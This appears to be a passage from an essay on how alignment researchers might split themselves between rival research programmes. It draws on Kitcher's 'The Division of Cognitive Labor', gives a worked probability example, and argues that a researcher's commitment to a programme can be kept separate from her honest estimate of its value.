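Ruth doesn't have to settle any of this before choosing a job. Suppose she thinks one more typical researcher would add the same value to either programme, but her training would make her three times as productive in A as in B. She should work on A even if she doesn't believe it is better than B.

A researcher might even have good reason to join the programme she thinks less likely to succeed. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher considered how scientists should divide themselves between rival methods when each extra person adds less than the one before. The community often does best when scientists split between the methods, even if they all agree which is most promising.

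For example, suppose nine researchers working on programme A have a 50% chance of solving a problem, and a tenth would raise this to 51%. One researcher working alone on programme B would have a 6% chance. If the two programmes succeed or fail independently, putting the tenth researcher on B instead gives a 53% chance that at least one programme solves the problem (1 − 0.5 × 0.94). The tenth researcher therefore adds three percentage points in B and only one in A, although A is about eight times as likely to succeed.

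If all ten people choose the programme most likely to succeed, nobody will work on B. Kitcher argued that less high-minded motives can produce a better division of labour. If the members of a successful team share the credit equally, the tenth person's expected share of the credit for solving the problem is about 5% in A and 6% in B, so an ambitious person might choose B.

Kitcher's argument assumes that scientists can tell when someone has solved the problem. Alignment researchers may get credit for popular or easily measured work whether or not it makes AI safer, and this could draw people towards programmes that are already crowded. Researchers also disagree about each programme's chances, so they can't just calculate how best to divide themselves among the programmes. But this disagreement helps to spread them out, because people tend to join the programme they favour.

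Christensen suggests that some kinds of research may go best when people are irrationally confident in their own ideas, because they will develop and defend a wider range of ideas. He thinks this confidence is still irrational, even if it is useful. It can also mislead funders who take it as evidence of a programme's value. Ruth can avoid this by keeping her commitment to a programme separate from her estimate of its value. She can spend her career on programme A and still tell a funder that B is just as likely to be the better one.
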